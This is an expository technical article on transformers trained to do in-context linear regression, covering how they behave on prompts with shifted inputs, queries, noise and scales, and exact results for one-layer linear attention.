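# Transformers trained to learn function classes in context: how they behave outside their training distribution

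## How a transformer is trained to learn functions from examples, and how to test what it learned

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to predict the output for a new input from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Large language models do this routinely. For example, given a few French words, each followed by its English translation, and then one more French word, they will usually translate the last word. These models are transformers, which turn a sequence into a prediction through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from different positions in the sequence. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether the model worked out the task from the examples or recognised one of the many tasks in its training text.

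In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on numbers instead of text. They chose a function class, such as all linear functions of 20 inputs, and generated each training prompt from a new random function in that class. Linear regression is a good test case because statisticians already know the right answers, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A researcher can therefore run a textbook method and the transformer on the same prompt and compare the results.

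Small transformers of this kind are already used in place of retraining in work on data tables and in scientific applications. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) warn in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that real data may differ from the training data in ways that tests on matching data do not reveal. A model that has learned a general procedure would still work on such data, but one that has learned something narrower may give wrong answers without any sign that they are wrong.

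### The training setup

A prompt is a list

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_k, f(x_k), x_query

in which the pairs are the context examples, the outputs f(xᵢ) are their labels, and the final input is the query. The model must predict f(x_query). In the linear case f(x) = w·x, where w is a vector of 20 weights. This weight vector is the task. For every prompt the training program draws a new w and new inputs, each coordinate an independent normal number with mean 0 and variance 1.

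Training does not wait for the end of the prompt. Write Pⁱ for the prefix that holds the first i examples followed by the next input, and M for the model. The loss for one prompt is

(1/(k+1)) · Σ (M(Pⁱ) − f(xᵢ₊₁))², summed over i = 0, …, k,

and training lowers the average of this quantity over random prompts. A prompt with 41 inputs therefore supplies 41 prediction problems, from a blind guess with no examples up to a prediction with 40. Attention runs only backwards in this architecture, so each prediction depends on the current input and the pairs before it, and a single pass through the network produces all 41.

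The standard model of Garg and colleagues is a GPT-2 transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, internal vectors of width 256 and 9.5 million parameters. A learned linear map converts inputs and labels to that width, and another converts the output to a single number, the prediction. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts at each step, or 32 million functions in total. At first, inputs had only 5 non-zero coordinates and each prompt had 11 pairs. Every 2,000 steps, one more coordinate and two more pairs were added until the prompts reached full size. This curriculum sped up training, but in 20 dimensions a model trained without it was about as accurate and robust. Other groups have kept the design. Naim and colleagues trained networks of the same size on polynomials, and *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023)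 used 12-layer and 16-layer versions for linear regression with 10 inputs.

On new prompts from the training distribution, the 2022 model reached a normalized error of 0.0006 with 40 examples. Normalized error here is squared error divided by 20, the average squared label, so always predicting zero scores 1. The model must compute its answer from the examples rather than recall a past task. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training weight vectors would leave an error of about 0.2. Least squares is the natural candidate for the model's computation.

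### Least squares and ridge regression

Stack the context inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. Least squares chooses the weight vector that minimizes ‖Xw − y‖², the total squared error on the examples. When several vectors fit equally well, it takes the shortest. Ridge regression minimizes ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², where the penalty λ pulls the weights towards zero, and its solution is

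ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Setting λ = 0 gives least squares whenever the inverse exists, which requires at least as many independent examples as coordinates. With fewer examples, the shortest weight vector that fits them is ŵ = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X.

For instance, if the true weights in two dimensions are (2, 1) and the query is (4, 1), the correct answer is 9. The first example is the input (1, 1) with label 3. Many weight vectors fit it, including (3, 0), (0, 3) and the true one. Least squares uses the shortest, (1.5, 1.5), which gives a prediction of 7.5. If the second example is the input (1, 0) with label 2, only (2, 1) fits both examples, and the prediction becomes 9.

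If we triple the labels to 9 and 6 and keep the inputs the same, least squares predicts 22.5 after one example and 27 after two, three times its earlier predictions. Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 6.4 from the two original examples, which is too low because the penalty shrinks the weights even though these labels contain no noise. Tripling the labels also triples its prediction, to 19.2.

### Which predictor minimizes the training loss

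Ahuja and Lopez-Paz prove what a perfectly trained model would compute, using arguments that they describe as standard. Let p be a prompt prefix, y the label to predict, and m(p) the average of y over all the tasks and noise values that could have produced p, each weighted by its probability given p. This average is the posterior mean. For any predictor M, the expected squared error splits in two:

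E(M(p) − y)² = E(M(p) − m(p))² + E Var(y | p).

Once p is known, M(p) − m(p) is a constant and y − m(p) averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. The last term measures how uncertain the label remains after the examples, and it does not depend on the model. The first term reaches zero only if M(p) = m(p). Each prefix length contributes its own term to the loss, so the best predictor, called the Bayes predictor, equals the posterior mean at every length.

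For linear tasks it has a formula. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the labels carry normal noise of variance σ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior probability of w is

−‖Xw − y‖² / (2σ²) − wᵀΣ⁻¹w / 2.

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is normal and its mean is at its peak. Multiplying by −2σ² shows that the peak minimizes ‖Xw − y‖² + σ²wᵀΣ⁻¹w, which is ridge regression when Σ is the identity. The optimal prediction for a query x is therefore xᵀ(XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀy (Theorem 1 of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz). If every weight has variance τ², the penalty is σ²/τ², so noisier labels call for more shrinkage. When Σ is the identity and the noise goes to zero, the prediction becomes that of least squares, which uses the shortest weight vector that fits the examples when there are too few to determine w (Theorem 2).

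That choice depends on the training tasks. In the two-dimensional example, if the first weight typically varied twice as much as the second, the Bayes prediction would be 10.2 instead of 7.5 after one example, but still 9 after two. If the training tasks come from a fixed list, the posterior mean is instead a weighted average of the listed tasks, with most weight on those that fit the examples best. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) calls the best predictor for the list the "memorizing solution" and uses "generalizing solution" only for ridge regression, which is best for fresh Gaussian tasks. In both cases the prior is the training distribution of tasks, as Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) make explicit in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

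Real transformers can come close to this ideal. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained a 16-layer model on linear functions of 8 inputs, and its predictions closely matched those of least squares when the labels were exact. With noisy labels, the ridge penalty that best fit the trained models' predictions was σ²/τ², as predicted. Among the algorithms compared, a single step of gradient descent best matched the one-layer models, though not very closely. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression than least squares, even without noise.

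### Where the loss gives no guidance

The two theorems hold only on prompts that training can produce. Forty examples with noisy labels fit no linear function of 20 inputs, so they never occur when a model is trained on exact labels. The model could give any answer on such a prompt and still have a perfect training loss.

Normally distributed inputs can in principle fall anywhere, but extreme ones are very unlikely to appear in training. The chance that a 20-dimensional input is at least three times its typical length is below one in 10²⁵, and the whole training run contains only about 1.3 billion inputs. Errors on such inputs would add almost nothing to the expected loss, so training would not correct them. According to Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, the model's behavior on such prompts depends on inductive biases: the architecture, the optimizer and the form of the loss.

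Test prompts can depart from training in six ways.

- Input shift changes the distribution of all inputs, query included. A model trained on inputs centred on zero might receive inputs centred on 2.
- Query shift changes the query alone. The context inputs might all share one pattern of signs while the query has another.
- Task shift draws new tasks of the same kind from a different distribution, for example a weight vector missing from the fixed list used in training.
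- Noise shift changes the errors in the labels, as when a model trained on exact labels meets noisy ones.
- Scale shift changes magnitudes: coefficients between −5 and 5, say, after training on coefficients between −1 and 1.
- Class shift changes the kind of function, for instance to quadratic functions after training on linear ones.

These kinds of shift overlap, since larger coefficients are also new tasks. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) counts noisy and nonlinear labels as task shift and calls input shift "covariate shift". More importantly, the shifts differ in whether they change the best prediction for a given prompt. Changing only the inputs leaves it the same, but adding noise changes the best method from least squares to ridge regression, so a model that still computed least squares would no longer make the best prediction.

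### Properties that identify least squares

Besides measuring error on shifted prompts, we can test a model by changing a prompt in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer and checking whether the change has the same effect on the prediction. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) give general definitions in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*: a change to the prompt is an invariance if the correct answer stays the same, and an equivariance if the correct answer changes in a corresponding way. Four properties of least squares are useful for this test.

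The tripled example showed scale equivariance in the labels, meaning that multiplying every context label by c also multiplies the prediction by c. Linearity in the query means that, with the examples held fixed, the prediction is ŵ·x for a single vector ŵ. Garg and colleagues checked this by moving the query along a straight line and by computing the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which should equal ŵ everywhere. The prediction also should not depend on the order of the examples. A GPT-2 model encodes the position of each entry, so it would have to learn this invariance from data.

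The fourth property is that applying the same invertible linear change to all the inputs, including the query, leaves the least-squares prediction unchanged, provided there are enough examples to determine the weights. In the two-dimensional example, doubling the first coordinate of every input gives the examples (2, 1) with label 3 and (2, 0) with label 2, and the query (8, 1). The least-squares prediction is still 9, while the ridge regression prediction with λ = 1 changes from 6.4 to 8.5. With only the first example, the least-squares prediction also changes, from 7.5 to 10.2.

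Simpler methods share some of these properties, so no single test settles the matter:

| Method | Scales with the labels | Linear in the query | Ignores example order | Ignores invertible changes of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, enough examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Least squares, too few examples | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ridge regression, fixed penalty | yes | yes | yes | no |
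| One gradient step from zero | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Average label of the nearest examples | yes | no | yes | no |

The gradient step shows how much the last column can matter. It estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, and Zhang and colleagues point out that for inputs with covariance Λ the prediction tends to xᵀΛw, which is correct only if Λ is the identity. With long enough prompts and standard normal inputs, this method would seem to learn linear functions correctly, and changing the input covariance would reveal the error.

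### Why a matching error is not enough

Suppose a predictor computes least squares and then cuts off every output at ±40. Labels in the 20-dimensional setup have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a label beyond 40 would very likely never appear during training, and the predictor's training error would be the same as that of least squares. If the labels are multiplied by ten, however, roughly a third of the correct answers lie beyond the cutoff. The predictor is therefore not scale equivariant, but even extensive testing on ordinary prompts would probably not show this.

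Comparing predictions directly is better than comparing errors, because two methods can have equal errors but make different predictions. Akyürek and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each textbook method. But they averaged over prompts from the training distribution, so their results don't show whether the predictions also match outside it.

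Naim and colleagues define two kinds of in-context learning. In-distribution in-context learning requires small errors when functions, examples and queries all come from the training distribution. Distribution-independent in-context learning requires small errors on every function in the class, at every query, from any examples that determine the function. Least squares meets the stricter definition for linear functions. The transformers they trained met only the weaker one. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) likewise disputes the informal inference that a model has learned a generalizable procedure if it does in-context regression well.

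*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gap can be. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, then made the targets ten times larger. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸, while a scale-equivariant method's would have grown by a factor of 100. A good in-distribution score also doesn't reliably identify the more robust model. When Ahuja and Lopez-Paz moved the mean of the inputs, the ranking of their models on ordinary prompts did not predict the ranking on shifted ones.

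## One model trained on linear regression, tested on altered prompts

After training the model, Garg and colleagues tested it on prompts from outside its training distribution, changing one or two properties of the prompts at a time. For each kind of prompt, they compared the model's error with that of least squares. Later researchers have repeated and extended these tests and disputed how to interpret the results.

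The model is the 12-layer transformer described above. The errors below are normalized and averaged over 1,280 prompts. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in every test except the one with rescaled prompts, where the labels are not their usual size.

### Accuracy on ordinary prompts

With fewer than 20 examples, least squares recovers only the projection of the weight vector onto the span of the example inputs, so its expected error after k examples is 1 − k/20. With 20 or more examples, its error is zero. The transformer's error fell at about the same rate, reaching 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

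Two simpler methods did much worse. One predicts the average label of the three examples nearest to the query. The other, the averaging method, is the single gradient step from zero described earlier. Its expected error on these prompts is 21/k, or about 0.53 with 40 examples, and the best step size lowers it only to 0.34. The transformer's error is more than 500 times smaller, so it must be doing more than one such step.

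Memorized prompts do not explain the result either. The inputs of a 40-example prompt contain 800 numbers, so training almost certainly never produced a prompt similar to the one being tested. To strengthen the argument against memorized weight vectors, Garg and colleagues trained a model on only 10,000 weight vectors, with new inputs in every prompt. It came close to the accuracy of the standard model, even though the best match among 10,000 vectors leaves an error of about 0.5 on a new task. In a separate experiment, they trained models on fixed sets of whole prompts, inputs included. A model trained on 100,000 prompts learned something useful, but it took a million to come close to the standard model.

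### The prediction as a function of the query

The model did well on both checks of linearity in the query. Garg and colleagues moved the query along random straight lines through the origin. With 20 or 40 examples, the output stayed close to the true function unless the query was much longer than a typical training input. With 10 examples, it followed the projected weight vector, as least squares would.

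The gradient of the prediction pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the projected weight vector at every prompt length. Garg and colleagues normalized both vectors before comparing them, so the result confirms the direction of ŵ but not its length.

Multiplying the query by up to 2, or dividing it by up to 16, raised the error only a little. The error grew slowly beyond that range. The model's prediction is therefore close to linear in the query around those seen in training, and less linear further away.

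### Inputs with an unusual spread

In ordinary prompts the inputs vary equally in all directions. For the skewed-covariance test, Garg and colleagues picked 20 perpendicular directions at random and made the variance along the i-th proportional to 1/i². They then rescaled the inputs to keep their average squared length at 20. The largest variance is about 12.5 and the smallest about 0.03, a ratio of 400. The three directions with the most variance account for 85% of the average squared label, so a few examples can remove most of the error.

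The model matched least squares up to 10 examples, including the sharp early drop in error. Least squares then keeps improving and reaches zero error at 20 examples, because skewed inputs are an invertible linear change of ordinary ones. The model's error levelled off instead. It was still less than half that of the nearest-neighbour method in most cases, but the model lacks one of the four properties that identify least squares.

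A method that improves its estimate in a limited number of steps could behave this way. Gradient descent, for example, must keep its steps small enough for the direction in which the inputs vary most, so it learns very slowly along the direction in which they vary least. The test does not show whether the transformer works like this.

Garg and colleagues also drew all inputs, including the query, from a random 10-dimensional subspace, again keeping their average squared length unchanged. Ten examples are enough to determine the linear function on that subspace, so least squares has zero error with ten or more. The model's error was 0.036 with 10 examples, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.00057 with 40. With 20 examples, its error was lower than the 0.02 it has on ordinary prompts.

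On an ordinary prompt, XXᵀ can be inverted with up to 20 examples, and XᵀX with 20 or more. With more than 10 examples from a 10-dimensional subspace, neither matrix has an inverse, so a method that relied on one would fail. Least squares avoids this problem by using the pseudo-inverse. Garg and colleagues take the model's low error between 10 and 20 examples as a sign that it has a valid way of handling linearly dependent inputs.

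The model had already been trained on some prompts whose inputs lay in a subspace, because the curriculum set some coordinates of every input to zero during the first 30,000 of the 500,000 training steps. But those subspaces always lay along the coordinate axes, while the test subspaces point in random directions. Training without the curriculum also made little difference to robustness, except that the model did slightly better on skewed inputs.

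### Queries that do not resemble the examples

An orthant is a region in which every coordinate has a fixed sign, like a quadrant in two dimensions. Twenty dimensions have 2²⁰ orthants, or about a million. For each prompt, Garg and colleagues chose one orthant at random and restricted all the context inputs to it, but drew the query as usual. The query almost always landed in a different orthant, with about half of its signs differing from those of the context inputs.

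The nearest-neighbour method did badly here, as expected, because it relies on finding similar examples. Least squares is unaffected once it has 20 examples, because they determine w wherever they lie. The transformer's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40. Garg and colleagues describe the transformer as unaffected by the mismatch and close to least squares. That is fair relative to the score of 1 for predicting zero, but the errors were three times those on ordinary prompts with 20 examples and nearly seven times with 40, so the shift did make the transformer less accurate.

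The mismatch between query and examples may not be what causes the extra error. Forcing all the examples into one orthant also skews them, so that their mean square is about 13 along the line through the middle of the orthant and 0.36 in every perpendicular direction. The skewed-covariance test had already shown that the model is less accurate on uneven inputs. The skew also makes this a stricter test of the averaging method, whose error would approach 7.7 on long prompts of this kind, far worse than predicting zero.

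The released code, *in context learning* by Tsipras and Garg (2022), also includes a harsher version in which the query lies in the opposite orthant, but this version is not in the code's standard list of evaluations.

The other two query tests have simple correct answers. In one, the query is perpendicular to all the context inputs, which is possible with up to 19 examples. Tsipras and Garg remove the part of an ordinary query that lies in the span of the examples, then rescale the rest to the original length. The examples carry no information about this query's label, so the best prediction is zero and the best expected error is 1. Least squares predicts zero, and the transformer's error was close to 1. A method that averaged nearby labels would have an expected error above 1, because it would predict a non-zero value unrelated to the label.

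In the other test the query repeats one of the examples, so its label is already in the prompt. The model's error was 0.001 with 10 examples, 0.001 with 20 and 0.0005 with 40. The result for 10 examples is the most informative, because on an ordinary query even least squares has an expected error of 0.5 at that length. The model evidently uses the repeated input. Least squares would too, as would copying the label of the nearest example, so the test can't distinguish between these methods.

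### Noisy labels

The noise test adds normally distributed noise with variance 1 to each label. This noise is small, since the labels have an average square of 20 without it. Tsipras and Garg then shrink the noisy labels slightly to restore their usual variance. Their code also adds noise to the query's label, so even a method that knew the true weights would score about 0.05.

Garg and colleagues report that the model closely tracked least squares at most prompt lengths. It also reproduced the temporary rise in error, called double descent, that least squares shows when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Ridge regression would do better here, but training on exact labels would not have favored it. The model's errors are therefore good evidence that it kept using something close to least squares on prompts that its training loss did not cover.

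### Rescaled weights and inputs

Garg and colleagues multiplied either the weight vector or all the inputs by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3. With 20 or more examples, least squares has zero error in every case. How bad the model's errors are depends on what they were divided by, which is unclear from the published material.

The paper defines normalized error as squared error divided by the number of dimensions. The function that collects the results in Tsipras and Garg's code does the same, dividing by 20 at every scale. But multiplying the weights or the inputs by s multiplies the average squared label by s², so if the published figures come directly from this function, predicting zero would score s² instead of 1. The published plot suggests that the errors were also divided by s², because it has one least-squares curve for all the scales, and least squares would otherwise need a different curve for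 each. A later plotting step could have made that correction, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

The table gives the errors with 40 examples. The last two columns show what they would mean if the divisor was always 20.

| Scale | Reported error, weights rescaled | Reported error, inputs rescaled | Score for predicting zero if the divisor is 20 | Weights: error relative to that score | Inputs: error relative to that score |
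|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 270% |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 | 9 | 0.3% | 6% |

The choice matters most when the inputs are scaled. If the errors already include the correction, the model's error is 70% lower than that of predicting zero when inputs shrink to a third, but only 42% lower when they triple. If the divisor was always 20, tripling the inputs does little harm, but when they shrink to a third, the model's error is almost three times that of predicting zero.

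Either way, rescaling the inputs always did more damage than rescaling the weights, by a factor of between 16 and 250. The two errors at a given scale are comparable because both kinds of rescaling multiply the labels by the same factor. A one-layer model helps to explain the difference, because its response to each change can be worked out exactly. The trained transformer is also not exactly scale equivariant. If it were, its error relative to predicting zero would stay at 0.06% whatever the size of the weights, but with tripled weights it is either 2.8% or 0.3%.

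Doubling the query alone did much less harm, raising the error only a little. With rescaled inputs, the model therefore seems to have trouble mostly with working out the weights from the examples, and less with applying them to the query.

### Larger models and more dimensions

Garg and colleagues repeated the tests with models of 3, 6 and 12 layers (12 being the standard size), in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 dimensions. For each combination of size and dimension, they trained three models from different random starting points. The latest version of the paper gives the model sizes as 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters, while the conference version gives 3.4, 7.6 and 22.4 million. Each difference matches the size of GPT-2's table of word embeddings, which these models don't use because their inputs are numbers.

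The researchers measured each error with twice as many examples as dimensions, except for perpendicular queries, where the number of examples can be at most one fewer than the number of dimensions. Larger models were usually more accurate on altered prompts, including those with skewed inputs or mismatched orthants. The gain was often large even when the improvement on ordinary prompts was small in absolute terms, so the error on ordinary prompts alone would have understated the benefit of a larger model.

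With noisy labels, the 6-layer model's error was already close to that of least squares, which left little room for improvement. Perpendicular queries were easier still. Even the smallest model reached the best possible error of 1 on them, so passing that test is weak evidence that a model uses a sophisticated procedure.

Unlike in the other tests, Garg and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and error when they doubled the inputs. The three training runs also gave very different errors on this test, even in 10 dimensions. For mismatched orthants and skewed inputs, the runs differed widely from 30 dimensions upwards. The runs agreed closely on ordinary prompts and most of the other tests.

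One would expect these differences if the training loss does not determine how a model behaves on such prompts. The three models had the same architecture and training distribution and differed only in their random seeds, yet they learned procedures that performed equally well on ordinary prompts but not on altered ones. A single trained model is weak evidence about how transformers in general respond to rescaled inputs.

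### What the tests rule out and what they leave open

The orthant test rules out a method that predicts the query's label from the most similar examples in the prompt. The subspace test shows that the model can still predict well when the example inputs are linearly dependent. Together with the low error on ordinary prompts, these results also rule out the averaging method. The model must somehow correct for how the context inputs are spread, as least squares does by inverting a matrix.

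Ridge regression with a very small penalty would also pass both tests, as would gradient descent with enough steps, so passing them doesn't establish that the model computes least squares exactly. Both methods compute a weight vector from the examples and apply it to the query, so they can handle a query in another orthant. The levelling-off on skewed inputs and the errors on rescaled ones suggest that the model uses an approximation that works best on inputs like those in training.

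*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) goes further and argues that such models do not implement linear regression. Its experiments used transformers trained from scratch on Gaussian, bimodal and uniform distributions. Every model had "boundary values", and performance fell substantially when labels in the prompt went beyond them. According to the paper, the models predict by a projection from "nearby" sequences in the training data, and the form of the projection depends on the training distribution.

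The orthant test does not address this objection, because it rules out reliance on similar examples within the prompt, and the objection is about similar sequences from training. The argument against memorization is more relevant, but it only rules out retrieving a single stored prompt or weight vector, and a model might combine many. Any such combination would have to be very flexible, since the model agrees with least squares almost perfectly on new tasks and still works when the inputs lie in a random subspace.

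The rescaled prompts are also a weak test of the claim about boundary values. Tripling the weights gives labels with a standard deviation of about 13, and only about one in a hundred exceeds 35, roughly the largest label that training would have produced. Testing what happens beyond that range requires much larger weights.

Garg and colleagues concluded that the model "has learned to perform linear regression with some generality". The tests support this for prompts that combine familiar inputs in unfamiliar ways. They provide less evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the training distribution covered the whole input space. During training, the model saw an average of more than a thousand inputs from each of the roughly one million orthants. In the orthant test, only the pairing of the query with its examples was new. No test used a model whose training had excluded part of the input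 space.

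## A one-layer model whose response to each shift can be calculated

Researchers have worked out exactly what training produces in a very simple transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Linear attention omits the softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the layer's output is a polynomial in its inputs. The formula for the trained layer's output gives the effect of every change to the prompt. It also helps explain why Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model lost more accuracy when the inputs were rescaled than when the target function's weights were.

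### One layer as one step of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, chose weights by hand that make such a layer carry out one step of gradient descent on the context examples. Each example enters the layer as a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query enters as (x, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown label. The layer updates the query token as follows:

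1. The key and query matrices drop the labels, so the attention score between example i and the query is the inner product xᵢ·x.
2. The value matrix keeps only the example's label and flips its sign, which gives −yᵢ.
3. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds up the results over the m examples, and multiplies the sum by η/m, where η is a constant in the weights.

The query's last entry therefore changes from 0 to −(η/m) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), and a final sign flip gives the prediction

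ŷ = (η/m) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

One step of gradient descent from w = 0 gives the same prediction. The squared-error loss (1/2m) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² has gradient −(1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ at that point, so a step with learning rate η gives the weight vector (η/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ, whose inner product with the query x is ŷ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have labels 3 and 2, and the query is (4, 1). The scores are 5 and 4, so with η = 1 the layer predicts (3·5 + 2·4)/2 = 11.5, while the correct answer is 9.

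The layer also replaces each label yᵢ in the context with yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ, the error that remains after the first gradient step. A second layer with the same weights then takes a second gradient step, so a stack of L layers can take L steps.

Training finds nearly the same weights as the hand-built ones. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear layer on prompts of ten examples, each with ten input values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and compared it with a gradient step at the best learning rate. The two had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones, after a correction for scale, also left the loss unchanged. The layer and the gradient step still matched when they widened the range of the inputs, enlarged the weight vectors, or drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. With larger inputs, the loss of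 both rose sharply because a learning rate tuned to small inputs is too high for large ones.

### What training converges to

Zhang and colleagues proved a more general result, for inputs that vary by different amounts in different directions. In their setup the training inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance Λ, the weight vectors are standard normal, the labels are exact, and every training prompt has n examples. The loss counts only the error on the query. The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over all possible prompts. If the weights start small and in a particular block structure, gradient flow reaches a global minimum, even though the loss is not convex. The trained layer's prediction for a test prompt with m examples is then

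ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/n) Λ + (tr(Λ)/n) I,

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. The prompt supplies the average of input times label. Γ⁻¹ stays fixed after training and approaches Λ⁻¹ as the training prompts get longer.

A short calculation shows where Γ comes from. With exact labels, the average of each input times its label equals Sw, where S = (1/m) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. A layer that stores the matrix A predicts xᵀASw, which is correct for every task and query only if AS is the identity. In the limit of a long prompt, S equals Λ, so A should be Λ⁻¹. In a shorter prompt, S varies randomly around Λ, and the fixed matrix with the lowest average error is E[S]·E[S²]⁻¹. For normal inputs and prompts of length n, E[S²] = ΓΛ, so this matrix is Γ⁻¹.

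The extra terms in Γ make the predictions too small. With 20 standard normal inputs and 40 examples per training prompt, Γ is 1.525 times the identity, so the layer multiplies the average by 0.66. Its normalized error with 40 test examples is 0.34, the same as the averaging method's with its best step size. More test examples can lower the error only to 0.12, because the predictions remain a third too small. In general, Zhang and colleagues show that the excess error has one part that shrinks like 1/m and another that shrinks like 1/n², which only longer training prompts can reduce.

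### Shifts in tasks, labels and queries

The layer's prediction is proportional to the labels, so the layer is exactly scale equivariant, and longer weight vectors do not increase its relative error. New directions for the weight vector do not increase it either if the training prompts were long. If they were shorter, the layer shrinks its predictions towards zero, and it does so more when the inputs vary less along the weight vector. For example, if the training prompts have 40 examples in 20 dimensions and the average input variance is 1, then on a long test prompt the layer predicts 89% of the correct answer when the variance along the weight vector is 5, but only 17% when it is 0.1.

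Noise in the labels adds a term to the prediction that averages to zero and shrinks as the prompt gets longer. In the standard setup with 40 examples, noise of variance 1 would add about 0.01 to the normalized error of 0.34. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also allows nonlinear labels, for which the layer comes close to the best linear predictor on long prompts. For example, if each label is the square of one input coordinate, the average of input times label is close to zero. The prediction is therefore also close to zero, which is the best a linear function without a constant term can do.

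The effect of query shift depends on whether the query is chosen independently of the examples. If it is, the prediction approaches xᵀw as the prompt gets longer, however unusual the query x is. On a short prompt, random variation in S can cause large errors for some queries. With 40 standard normal examples in 20 dimensions, the variance within the prompt typically ranges from about 0.1 in one direction to about 2.6 in another, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. The prediction is less than a tenth of the correct answer for a query along the first direction, and about 1.7 times the correct answer for one along the second. If Λ is the identity, the prediction for a query perpendicular to all the examples is zero, as it is with least squares.

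### Shifts in the inputs

If the test inputs have a different covariance, Λ′, the prediction on long prompts approaches xᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w, because the stored matrix no longer cancels the covariance of the prompt. Least squares avoids this error because it computes the inverse covariance from the prompt.

The simplest shift multiplies every input, including the query, by c. Each label then scales by c too, so the average of input times label scales by c². The query contributes another factor of c, so the prediction scales by c³. The correct answer scales only by c, so the prediction is off by a factor of c². It is nine times the correct answer when c = 3 and a ninth of it when c = 1/3.

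| Change to a long prompt | Correct answer changes by | Prediction changes by |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vector × c | c | c |
| Query × c | c | c |
| Context inputs × c, labels recomputed | 1 | c² |
| All inputs × c, labels recomputed | c | c³ |

The normalized error is (c² − 1)², which is 64 for tripled inputs and 0.79 for inputs at a third of their usual size. With 40 examples in both training and test prompts, the layer's error on tripled inputs is 42, whereas the 12-layer model's was at most 0.58. Inputs whose variance differs by direction can cause errors just as large, because a layer trained on standard normal inputs multiplies the answer along each direction by the variance in that direction. On long prompts with the skewed covariance that Garg and colleagues used, this gives a normalized error of about 84. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the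 expected error for any test covariance, including the effects of finite prompts and noisy labels.

Adding layers doesn't solve this problem by itself. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, calculated the error of L linear layers trained on long prompts with one fixed covariance. When all inputs grow by a factor c, the normalized error is (1 − c²)^(2L). For tripled inputs, the error is 64 with one layer and 4,096 with two, because each layer multiplies the remaining unsquared error by −8. For inputs at a third of their usual size, the error falls from 0.79 with one layer to 0.06 with twelve. The stored matrix sets the step size, and a step size that suits the training inputs is far too large for tripled ones.

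### Training on many input covariances

Training on many covariances does not enable the layer to cope with new ones. Zhang and colleagues gave each training prompt its own diagonal covariance Λ, with the variances drawn at random. Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the stored matrix is a compromise between the training covariances. With long prompts it tends to E[Λ²]·E[Λ³]⁻¹, where the averages are over those covariances.

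If the variances are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then E[Λ²] is 2 and E[Λ³] is 6 for each coordinate, so the layer stores 1/3 times the identity. Along a coordinate with variance λ, its prediction is λ/3 times the correct answer, which is right only if λ is 3. Averaged over new covariances from the training distribution, the prediction is a third of the correct answer. Training favors accuracy on high-variance coordinates because they contribute most to the labels and therefore to the loss. The normalized error is 1/3 however long the prompts are, while least squares has no error.

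The reason is the limited form of the layer's output. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), the output of L linear-attention layers is a matrix polynomial of degree at most L in the covariance of the prompt's inputs. One layer can therefore only multiply the correct answer along a coordinate by aλ, with a fixed number a. This is a straight line through zero, and it equals 1 at a single value of λ. With L layers and step sizes a₁, …, a_L, the multiplier becomes

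1 − (1 − a₁λ)(1 − a₂λ)…(1 − a_Lλ),

which can stay near 1 over a range of variances. In the exponential example, two layers with step sizes 1/2 and 1/6 lower the error from 1/3 to 1/6. With the best choice of L step sizes the error is 2/((L + 1)(L + 2)), or about 0.01 for 12 layers.

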